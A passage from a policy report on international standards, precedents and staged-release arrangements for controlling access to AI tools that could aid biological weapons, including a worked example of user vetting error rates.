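ISO usually takes about three years to develop a standard, though it can publish less formal documents sooner. Its committees depend on experts whose employers pay for their time, which favours large companies and rich countries. Anyone can buy a published standard, so including the most sensitive tests would show an attacker which abilities matter most. ISO's DNA synthesis standard, ISO 20688-2, leaves others to decide which sequences are concerning. An access standard could likewise require "appropriate" checks for "high-risk" tools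 and leave the hardest judgements to each host.

Governments can give an ISO standard legal force by writing it into laws and contracts. World Trade Organization rules also generally require members to base technical regulations on relevant international standards. A country that based its access rules on an ISO standard could therefore more easily defend them against a complaint that they were a disguised trade barrier.

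### A standard spread by market power

A country with a large market can set a standard on its own. The new American purchasing rules for synthetic DNA will affect foreign suppliers this way. Mehta and Hopkins think such rules may spread screening around the world through economic incentives instead of diplomacy. They recommend using federal purchasing to extend the reach of screening, while aligning the American rules with ISO standards and building on NIST's tests.

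The same method could work for hosted AI tools. A funding agency could tell its grantees to buy access only from hosts that had passed an independent audit. A European or Chinese host that wanted those customers would have to pass it too. A host that lost its certification would lose revenue, which is a more immediate penalty than any the Biological Weapons Convention can impose.

Market power is much weaker against tools that people download for free. A DNA company makes and ships every order, so a buyer's conditions can apply to each one, but the developer of an open-weight model may have no customers to lose. Funders could put conditions on the grants that pay for such models, but these wouldn't bind a developer with other funding. Companies that sell mainly in China could also ignore an American rule.

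Other countries would have no vote on the American rule, which would strengthen the complaint that security checks serve commercial interests. A new American administration could drop it. The European Union could write a different rule for its own market, leaving a small host with two sets of audits. These problems would be smaller if the large markets adopted the same ISO standard and accepted one another's inspections.

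### Agreements among willing states

Governments can also start with a smaller group. The case for this grew stronger in November 2026, when a different disarmament forum in Geneva ended a conference on autonomous weapons. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that, after more than ten years of discussion, the forum's members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call to negotiate one.

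#### The Manchester Compact

Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November 2026 that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. These themes are general, so Britain would have to add detail on biology before the compact could serve as an access standard. A shared duty to report serious biological misuse would be a useful start, because hosts in different countries could learn from one another's cases.

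The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India, the European Union and the African Union. That gives it far more influence over AI than most coalitions have, but its statements are non-binding and it normally works by consensus. Trump's rejection of global AI regulation makes it unlikely that the whole group would agree to a strong statement. Britain may have to choose between a weak statement that everyone accepts and a more specific one that some countries sign. For biological tools, the more specific statement would probably be more useful if other countries could join later on the same terms.

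#### National AI security institutes

National AI security institutes, such as Britain's, have the technical staff that diplomatic bodies lack. Nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, though China wasn't a founding member. Institutes can examine a model before its release and discuss sensitive results privately. They could also check whether different laboratories get the same results when they run the same proxy test on several models, which is necessary before the test can be treated as a standard.

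However, many institutes depend on companies' cooperation and can't order a developer to withhold a model. Their work has also focused mostly on general-purpose models. To test specialised biological tools, they would have to work with hundreds of academic groups, few of which have staff to deal with a government tester.

#### Washington and Beijing

NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* urged the two presidents to begin work on AI and biological weapons when they met in September 2026. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) says calls for an international agreement to control the use of AI to make such weapons are "disconnected from reality". His scepticism is reasonable for a treaty that would need inspectors, since they could not count the copies of a model's weights, but it applies less to shared test methods. China and the United States would each want to know whether a model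 could help a terrorist, regardless of what the other did, so both could benefit from a better test without trusting each other.

Russia has proposed a separate binding convention against chemical and biological terrorism. Its envoy repeated the call in The Hague in November 2026, according to TASS's *Russian envoy says convention to combat chemical terrorism very necessary*. The treaty would cover the non-state users who worry people most, but governments would have to negotiate it from the beginning, and Resolution 1540 already requires national laws against such users.

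### Twenty recommendations with supporters in rival countries

Some common ground already exists outside government. In December 2025 INHR published 20 recommendations on AI and biology, endorsed by 14 organisations. The endorsers include Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, St Petersburg State University and the United Services Institution of India. The recommendations came out of a dialogue that began with the safety of military AI and set up a biology working group in May 2024. The group met experts in Geneva and Shanghai during 2025. Its members took part as individuals, and the recommendations don't necessarily represent all of their views.

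The wording shows where agreement was strongest. Governments should "establish" DNA screening policies for manufacturers, users and makers of benchtop machines, and these policies could include customer checks. Governments should also require regular safety evaluations of AI models for the gravest risks and develop the capacity to test models themselves. Testers should use safe proxies instead of making anything dangerous, and should assess models, robots and other tools together instead of one model at a time. Each government should also name an official point of contact on these risks and share information about threats.

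The recommendations on open models and treaties are worded much more cautiously. Governments should "consider" when it might be appropriate to limit access to weights, code or training data, and should hold dialogues to "investigate" international agreements. Sixteen of the 20 recommendations concern training, testing and rules that countries could adopt at home. The other four are about international cooperation, one of which supports expert scientific advice for the Biological Weapons Convention.

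This suggests that experts from rival countries can agree more easily on how to look for danger than on who should have access when they find it. The recommendations don't settle what a country is owed in return for accepting controls, which is the main concern of many developing countries. The endorsers are research centres and advocacy groups with an interest in biosecurity, not governments. The text cites the Tianjin guidelines as a useful precedent, but eight months later the US government tried to delete a reference to them in Geneva.

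### Dividing the work

| Route | Legal force | Speed | Who takes part | Technical skill | Power to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Binding treaty; the proposed mechanism would only advise | Very slow, with major decisions every five years | Nearly every country | Little now; more if members create the mechanism | None |
| WHO guidance | Voluntary | Moderate | Most countries, but not the United States | Strong on health and laboratories, limited on AI | None; institutions assess themselves |
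| ISO standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | About three years | National standards bodies, with many experts from industry | Strong if the right experts join | Through independent certifiers |
| American market rules | Binding on federally funded buyers | One to three years | The United States decides; foreign sellers adapt | Strong, through NIST | Tests, audits and loss of sales |
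| Manchester Compact | Probably a political commitment | Possibly 2027 | G20 members or a smaller group | Depends on other bodies | None announced |
| AI security institutes | Mostly voluntary | Months for a joint test | A small group of mainly richer countries | Strongest on AI models | Only where companies or laws give them access |

An access standard needs definitions, test methods, checks on users and enforcement, and different bodies are suited to each. ISO is the best place for definitions, because terms such as "biological AI tool" must mean the same thing in a contract in Kenya as in one in Canada. The convention's scientific mechanism, if members create it, could advise on which new capabilities matter for biological weapons. Its broad membership would make the categories of capability more acceptable, and its slow timetable would do less harm here than elsewhere, since broad categories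 change less often than models.

The AI security institutes should develop the test methods with biologists who work on the tools. The institutes can revise a test in months and keep its sensitive parts private. ISO could then publish the rest, including how to choose independent testers, report uncertainty and decide when a model needs testing again. Institutes from countries outside the current network would have to take part early. Otherwise China or India might reasonably treat the results as a foreign judgement on their tools.

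Checks on users require local knowledge as well as common rules. An ISO standard could list the kinds of evidence a host should accept, set a deadline for decisions and require hosts to allow appeals. WHO's regional offices could help smaller institutions meet the standard and suggest local reviewers. A host could then accept a Ugandan laboratory that had passed a recognised assessment, even if it had not heard of the laboratory before. The host would still decide on individual applications, since no international body has the staff to do so.

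Enforcement will have to come from national laws, research funders and large buyers. American and European market rules are the quickest way to press companies that sell access, while grant conditions can influence academic developers. The hardest case is a privately funded group that releases its model weights for free from a country with no relevant law. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention gives other members grounds to ask that country to act, but they can't make it agree that controls on a published model are necessary. By the time they raise the matter in Geneva, people elsewhere may already have copied the weights.

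## What must be in place before access is widened

An agreed standard would still need people to test each tool, check its users, notice misuse and reverse decisions that turn out badly. Biologists and governments have tightened and loosened rules on risky research before, and three cases are similar enough to be useful. The cases differ in who made the decision, what evidence those people had and how easily they could have reversed it.

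### Recombinant DNA after Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that an experiment might accidentally make a harmless organism infectious. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, and recommended stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, describes how NIH turned this advice into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only scientists with NIH funding, but other federal agencies adopted them and most companies chose to comply.

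The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA included no procedure for changing them. *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, by Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, counts this among the agency's failures. He thought the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months, but they stayed almost unchanged for two and a half years. The molecular biologists who wrote them had taken too little advice from experts on infection, who knew how unlikely it was that the standard laboratory bacterium could cause an epidemic. They had also preferred central decisions to local ones, so scientists had to wait for NIH before changing an ongoing project. Meanwhile, opponents sued the agency and members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research.

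Revised guidelines that took effect in January 1979 required NIH to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before its advisory committee met. The committee discussed the proposal and the public's comments in open session, and the NIH director made the final decision. The government also added 14 people to the committee, six of them from outside biology.

After that, NIH loosened the rules in steps. In January 1980 it lowered the containment requirements for some experiments with a bacterial strain used in about 80% of studies, and for many of them it let scientists notify a local committee instead of the agency. In July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. By then, two scientists had proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code. NIH's committee debated the idea for ten months and voted 17 to 3 for a version that stayed mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

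The evidence for loosening the rules was mostly accumulated experience, along with a 1977 workshop on the bacteria involved and advice from infection specialists. NIH could withhold grants from anyone who ignored the rules. It could also have used the same procedure to tighten them, but the changes that Johnson lists for 1980 and 1981 all loosened them.

A regulator of biological AI tools could follow the same order of steps, starting with the class of tools that most people use and experts understand best, but it wouldn't have the same ability to reverse a decision later. A laboratory has to keep doing physical work, so a stricter rule affects its next experiment, whereas someone who has already downloaded a model can ignore the rule.

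### The bird-flu pause

In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced in *Science* and *Nature* that they would pause research on making a dangerous bird-flu virus more transmissible in mammals. Two teams had already done such experiments, and a US advisory board had asked the journals to leave out some details. The researchers planned to stop for 60 days so that governments and the public could discuss the work, but the pause lasted about a year.

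The scientists also decided when to end the pause. In January 2013 they argued that they had explained the benefits and safety measures, and that governments had had time to review their policies. They asked colleagues in countries that had not yet set conditions for the research, including the United States, to keep waiting. Their case for resuming therefore depended on whether rules existed, and very little on new evidence that the experiments were safer than first thought.

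The arrangement had no provision for restarting the pause if the new rules failed. The US government later imposed its own pause, stopping new funding in October 2014 for certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses. It lifted that restriction in December 2017, after the health department had adopted a review process.

Researchers can evidently stop work quickly when they agree to. But this pause had only an end date, and when it arrived the researchers still had to decide what conditions should be met before work resumed. AI companies that hold back a model "for now" could easily end up in the same position.

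### Live smallpox virus

After smallpox was eradicated, two laboratories kept stocks of the live virus, one in Russia and one in the United States. WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)* describes the committee that has overseen research on these stocks since 1999. The committee has members from every WHO region and oversees all research with the live virus, inspections of the two sites, and the distribution of viral DNA to other researchers.

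A scientific subcommittee must approve each project that uses the live virus. In 2014, according to WHO, all the projects the subcommittee had approved in the latest round were extensions of earlier ones. The committee reports every year to the World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members take part. In 2024 the assembly accepted the committee's advice to keep the virus for research on vaccines, treatments and tests, and planned another review for 2029 or sooner.

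These rules can tighten, since the subcommittee can refuse an extension and the assembly could order the laboratories to destroy their stocks. The resolution that led to the committee was about destroying them. More than 25 years later, both laboratories still have the virus, so a review date alone doesn't guarantee change.

The arrangement also benefits countries that will never hold the virus. The *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024) explains that, under a 2007 resolution, the research must benefit public health and WHO members must be able to get the resulting countermeasures. Developing countries have asked for a similar exchange over AI tools.

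Of the three cases, this is the best precedent for a hosted AI tool, because a few sites hold the hazardous material, inspectors can visit them, and an outside committee approves each use. The arrangement has survived long periods of hostility between Washington and Moscow. It would not work for published weights, which could be on thousands of computers. It may also be weaker now that the United States has left WHO.

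### RAND's nine measures

None of these committees had to monitor thousands of users at once. RAND's August strategy for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks (RAND, 2026) is the most complete account of what that would take. It concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that the most dangerous thresholds had mostly not been crossed yet.

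The strategy has nine measures:

- three that limit access to dangerous information and tools, including safeguards for open models and managed access programmes
- one that expands the screening of products and customers for the materials an attacker would need
- three that deter attacks, through early warning, tracing the attacker and a fast response to outbreaks
- two that detect misuse, by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies, agencies and governments

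The three access measures and monitoring become much less effective once a developer publishes a model's weights. The other five measures would still work, because they don't depend on who holds the model. A government considering whether to allow the release of a risky tool's weights should therefore examine those five most closely. In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) urged the United States to invest in several of the same defences, including AI-enabled disease surveillance.

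RAND warns that some measures will take years to build and that several would be less effective if the United States acted alone. It wants work to start before the danger is undeniable. People who favour an if-then rule could accept this, since building a reporting system or a stock of vaccines doesn't restrict research. They would object only if governments used unfinished institutions as a reason to keep harmless tools closed.

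Much of the strategy is still a plan. In May 2026, RAND and Helena brought together 15 experts to work out what each measure would need, including ways to judge success, resources and the people who would have to cooperate. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* reports the results.

### What exists now

A phased regime needs at least eight capacities. Each of them exists in some form, though seldom for specialised biological tools.

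| Capacity | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testers | National AI security institutes, NIST and a few research groups | Staff and agreed tests for specialised biological tools |
| User verification | Company programmes, the IBBIS committee and CEPI's planned rules | Common criteria that let one host rely on another's checks |
| Monitoring | Logs kept by companies that host models | Reliable detection of slow misuse |
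| Incident reporting | EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and US reports on flagged DNA orders | A channel that connects AI companies, tool hosts and DNA suppliers across borders |
| Audit | Certifiers for ISO standards, and a proposed log for design tools | Organisations to run the log and people to read it |
| Appeals | Little beyond writing to the host again | Reasons, deadlines and a reviewer who didn't make the first decision |
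| Secure hosting | Large companies' servers and a published list of controls | Affordable shared hosting for academic tools |
| National contact points | Officials who deal with the Biological Weapons Convention | Contacts who understand AI and can act in an emergency |

A DNA supplier usually can't tell how a customer arrived at a sequence. *Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each design tool record what it did and sign the record with a cryptographic key tied to the hardware. Each entry would also contain a short code calculated from the entry before it, so if someone altered an old entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. A supplier could then trace a design back through several tools.

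The cryptography is mature, and Berke and colleagues think the larger obstacles are organisational. No organisation exists to run the shared records, the work would burden some laboratories much more than others, and few institutions have people who could review the logs and act on them. They recommend settling who would govern the system before spending more on the technology. They also suggest that DNA suppliers start with voluntary trials. A person running a copied model could choose not to keep a log, but a supplier might reasonably ask more questions about an order without one.

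Secure hosting is closer to ready. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls against 31 kinds of attack on model weights and estimates that an organisation could put them in place within 6 to 12 months. The controls are meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, and resisting a determined state would presumably take more. Few academic laboratories could put even these controls in place alone, which is another reason for them to share a host.

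### Uganda's trial of the WHO framework

In many countries the first gap is more basic than any of these. Uganda volunteered to test WHO's framework for responsible life sciences in a six-month, Canadian-funded trial that began in October 2023. WHO's *Piloting of the global guidance framework* (2024) reports the organisers' findings.

The work began with a survey of 36 organisations, including universities, government agencies, healthcare providers and drug companies. Over 90% did life sciences research, but 80% were unfamiliar with the framework. More than half reported a low understanding of dual-use research, yet 83% believed their own projects qualified as dual-use. This is a reason for caution about self-assessment, because people who are unsure what a term means can't reliably score how well they manage it.

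Three workshops then brought together 160 participants from health, agriculture, defence, universities and elsewhere. They found that Uganda had no law or policy for monitoring dual-use research, and that outside partners paid for most of the country's work on biosafety and biosecurity. The Office of the Prime Minister ran the trial, and the organisers considered its power to summon other ministries very important. They recommended choosing a lead agency early, and some of those surveyed also wanted the government to appoint national contacts.

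The funding covered only introducing the framework and raising awareness of it. According to a press release carried by ThePrint, the framework was expected to be fully operational by 2025, but when the trial ended Uganda still had to adapt it to national law and put it into practice.

Uganda did this with considerable political support, and after six months it had a plan and better-informed officials. A rule that let scientists use an AI tool only if their country had a complete biosecurity system would shut out Ugandan researchers for years, for reasons they can't control. It would be fairer to judge the laboratory, because a public health institute in Kampala can name a biosafety officer, train its staff and accept monitoring by the tool's host long before parliament passes a law. National institutions would still matter for investigating misuse, so donors who want security should pay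 for them as well as for workshops.

### Staff and money

International bodies have very few people for this work. The Biological Weapons Convention's support unit, for example, has four full-time staff. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) put the convention's annual budget at about $1.4 million, less than the $1.9 million cost of the single laboratory trial that measured how much chatbots helped novices.

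NIST is much larger but has many more duties. In 2024, Congress allowed it up to $10 million to set up its AI safety institute, which had to cover every kind of AI risk. The November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA gave NIST more work without guaranteeing money for it.

Experienced people are scarce too. Guerra said in a RAND (2026) podcast that she built the US government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks while working at NIST, and she now works at RAND. Movement like this spreads expertise, but a testing office that depends on a handful of specialists can lose much of its ability when one leaves. Long-term funding would probably help more than another one-off grant.

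### An invented example of vetting

A calculation with invented numbers shows why user checks need so many people. Suppose 100,000 people apply to use a tool, and 10 of them mean to cause harm. The checks catch 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly flag 1% of the honest ones. They would therefore flag 9 malicious applicants and about 1,000 honest ones, and staff would have to review them all to tell them apart.

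| | Malicious applicants | Honest applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 10 | 99,990 |
| Flagged | 9 | About 1,000 |
| Admitted | 1 | About 98,990 |

The checks are quite accurate, but almost everyone they flag is honest. Honest applicants outnumber malicious ones by about 10,000 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces far more false alarms than true ones. A flag raises the chance that an applicant is malicious from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 112, which justifies a closer look but not an automatic refusal.

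If a reviewer spends four hours on each flagged case, the host needs about 4,000 hours of work, or two and a half full-time staff. One tool would then take up more than half of the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit. Suppose the reviewers clear 95% of the honest applicants, but one of the nine malicious ones persuades them to grant access. Human review would then spare 950 honest scientists a wrongful refusal. The reviewers would still refuse 58 people, 50 of them honest, and the host would admit two malicious applicants instead of one.

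The 50 applicants need a way to appeal to someone who didn't handle their case. Malicious applicants can appeal too, and might use the reasons they receive to improve their next attempt, so the host should tell each applicant only which requirement they failed.

The errors also wouldn't be spread evenly among applicants. Suppose 5,000 of them work at institutions the host has never heard of, and the checks wrongly flag 10% of this group. The group would account for 500 of the 1,000 false alarms, although it makes up 5% of the applicants. The average error rate of 1% wouldn't show this difference, so a host should publish its error rates by region and type of institution.

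Tougher checks soon flag many more honest applicants for each extra attacker they catch. If the host flagged 5% of honest applicants to catch 95% of malicious ones, it would have about 4,000 more false alarms and catch, on average, 0.5 more attackers. That might be justified for a tool that could help start a pandemic, but hardly for one that predicts whether two proteins will bind.

Checks work much better on a small group in which attackers are more common. If only 1,000 people applied for the most dangerous tool and all 10 attackers were among them, the original checks would flag 9 attackers and about 10 honest people. Nearly half the flags would be correct, and a small committee could review each one. This is a strong practical reason to limit strict checks to the few tools in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's upper levels.

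Real hosts don't know their catch rate. They meet so few attackers that a year without a detected case could mean the checks work, nobody tried, or someone got through. They can learn more by submitting fictitious applications, as testers did when they ordered material from DNA suppliers under the name of an invented organisation. Since at least one attacker gets in even under these generous assumptions, a host also needs monitoring and the power to close an account.

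### One tool in four stages

This example is also invented. A research institute has built a model that suggests changes to viral proteins so that vaccines made from them protect against more strains. The same predictions might help someone evade immunity, so the institute puts the model in the highest of the Nuclear Threat Initiative's four risk levels.

In the table, italics mark the parts that come from published proposals. Everything else, including the order of the stages and all the time limits, is invented for illustration.

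| Stage | Conditions for entry | Evidence | Who decides | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In-house use | *Review of dual-use risks*; secure storage of the weights | *Tests on safe proxies* | The institute and its review board | Staff stop work and inform the board |
| 2. Vetted institutions, through an API | *Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use the tool*; appeals decided within 30 days | Outside testers repeat the proxy tests; fictitious applicants test the vetting | The host, if an independent panel agrees | The host can suspend access at once; the panel reviews the suspension within 14 days |
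| 3. Wider API access | *Identifiable, legitimate users*; incident reporting shared with other hosts | A year of monitoring without a grave incident; an outside audit; new tests with current AI agents | The panel | Return to stage 2 within a day after a grave incident or a failed test |
| 4. Publication of the weights | *Credible evidence that the developer can contain the risks*; working DNA screening and outbreak defences | Tests of versions with further training, with a margin for later improvements | A national authority, after consulting other countries' contact points | None |

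The user conditions at stages 2 and 3 come from Carter and Butchello, who recommend them for API users of level 4 and level 3 tools. WHO, in its framework, asks institutions to review dual-use research. The proxy tests follow proposals by Bloomfield and colleagues and the National Academies committee, and the condition at stage 4 comes from Özcan and colleagues. Expanding access to larger groups after each round of checks is the staged release that Bengio and colleagues describe. None of these proposals includes the panel or the rules for going back.

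#### Moving up, and moving back

At stage 1, only the institute's scientists and invited testers use the model. The testers check the model both on its own and with an AI agent, because an agent might let people without specialist training use it. If the results are worrying, the institute can stay at this stage indefinitely and run the model for vaccine groups, as one American national laboratory does with its epidemic model.

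At stage 2, perhaps 40 institutions would get access. The panel would include biologists, security specialists and members from several regions. It would have its own funding, because the host earns money or prestige from every user it admits. A Ugandan institute that the host wrongly refused could ask the panel to review the decision. The host would also approve outbreak teams in advance, and they would keep their access if the tool later had to move back a stage.

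Stage 3 needs a test that a tool could fail. The panel might require evidence that the tool is unlikely to double skilled users' success at a set of safe tasks. Nobody has yet published a trial that could provide this evidence. The large laboratory experiment measured novices using chatbots. Until someone publishes a suitable trial, the tool should stay at stage 2, and the panel should give the missing trial as the reason so that the developer knows what to fund.

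Suppose the tool reaches stage 3, and six months later a new AI agent uses it far more effectively than earlier agents. The tool now fails the repeated test, so the host returns it to stage 2 the next day. Some honest users lose access mid-project, but the host can stop new requests, fix the problem and apply to the panel again.

#### When the panel doesn't decide

A phased regime can fail through inaction. The 1976 recombinant DNA guidelines stayed in force long after the NIH director who issued them thought they needed revision, because nobody had planned how to change them. Widening access automatically when a panel misses its deadline would solve this, but a dangerous tool could then be opened up because the panel was short of staff. For stages 2 and 3, a reasonable compromise is to keep the current stage when a deadline is missed, require the panel to explain the delay publicly, and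 let the developer take the case to another body. Automatic widening should never apply to stage 4.

Developers will also argue that holding a tool back may protect nobody if a competitor has already published the weights of a similar one. The panel should take that argument seriously, but before accepting it should give both tools the same further training and test them. If the panel relied on a general resemblance between the tools, developers would use each release to justify releasing a slightly more capable one.

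#### The step that nobody can reverse

Before stage 4, a mistake causes delay or exposes the world to a risk until the host notices. After stage 4, the developer can't recall the copies or rely on built-in safeguards, which Guerra's team at RAND found cheap and easy to remove from open-weight general-purpose models.

Licensing the weights only to named users is less risky than publishing them, but one leak has the same result. The national authority should therefore treat even a limited release as one that might become public.

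Carter and Butchello's framework allows a full model to be released to everyone only at the lowest risk level, so this vaccine tool would have to fall from level 4 to level 1 before publication. That could happen if broad vaccines made its most worrying use much less dangerous, or if long testing showed that the first assessment was too pessimistic, but it may never happen. The new American rules on DNA orders don't apply in full until October 2027, so one of the main defences isn't ready for a release today.

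If the authority wrongly refuses to publish a model, some scientists will have to use it through an API for another year, and those who need to alter it may have to wait. The authority can correct that mistake at the next review, but it can't undo a wrongful release.
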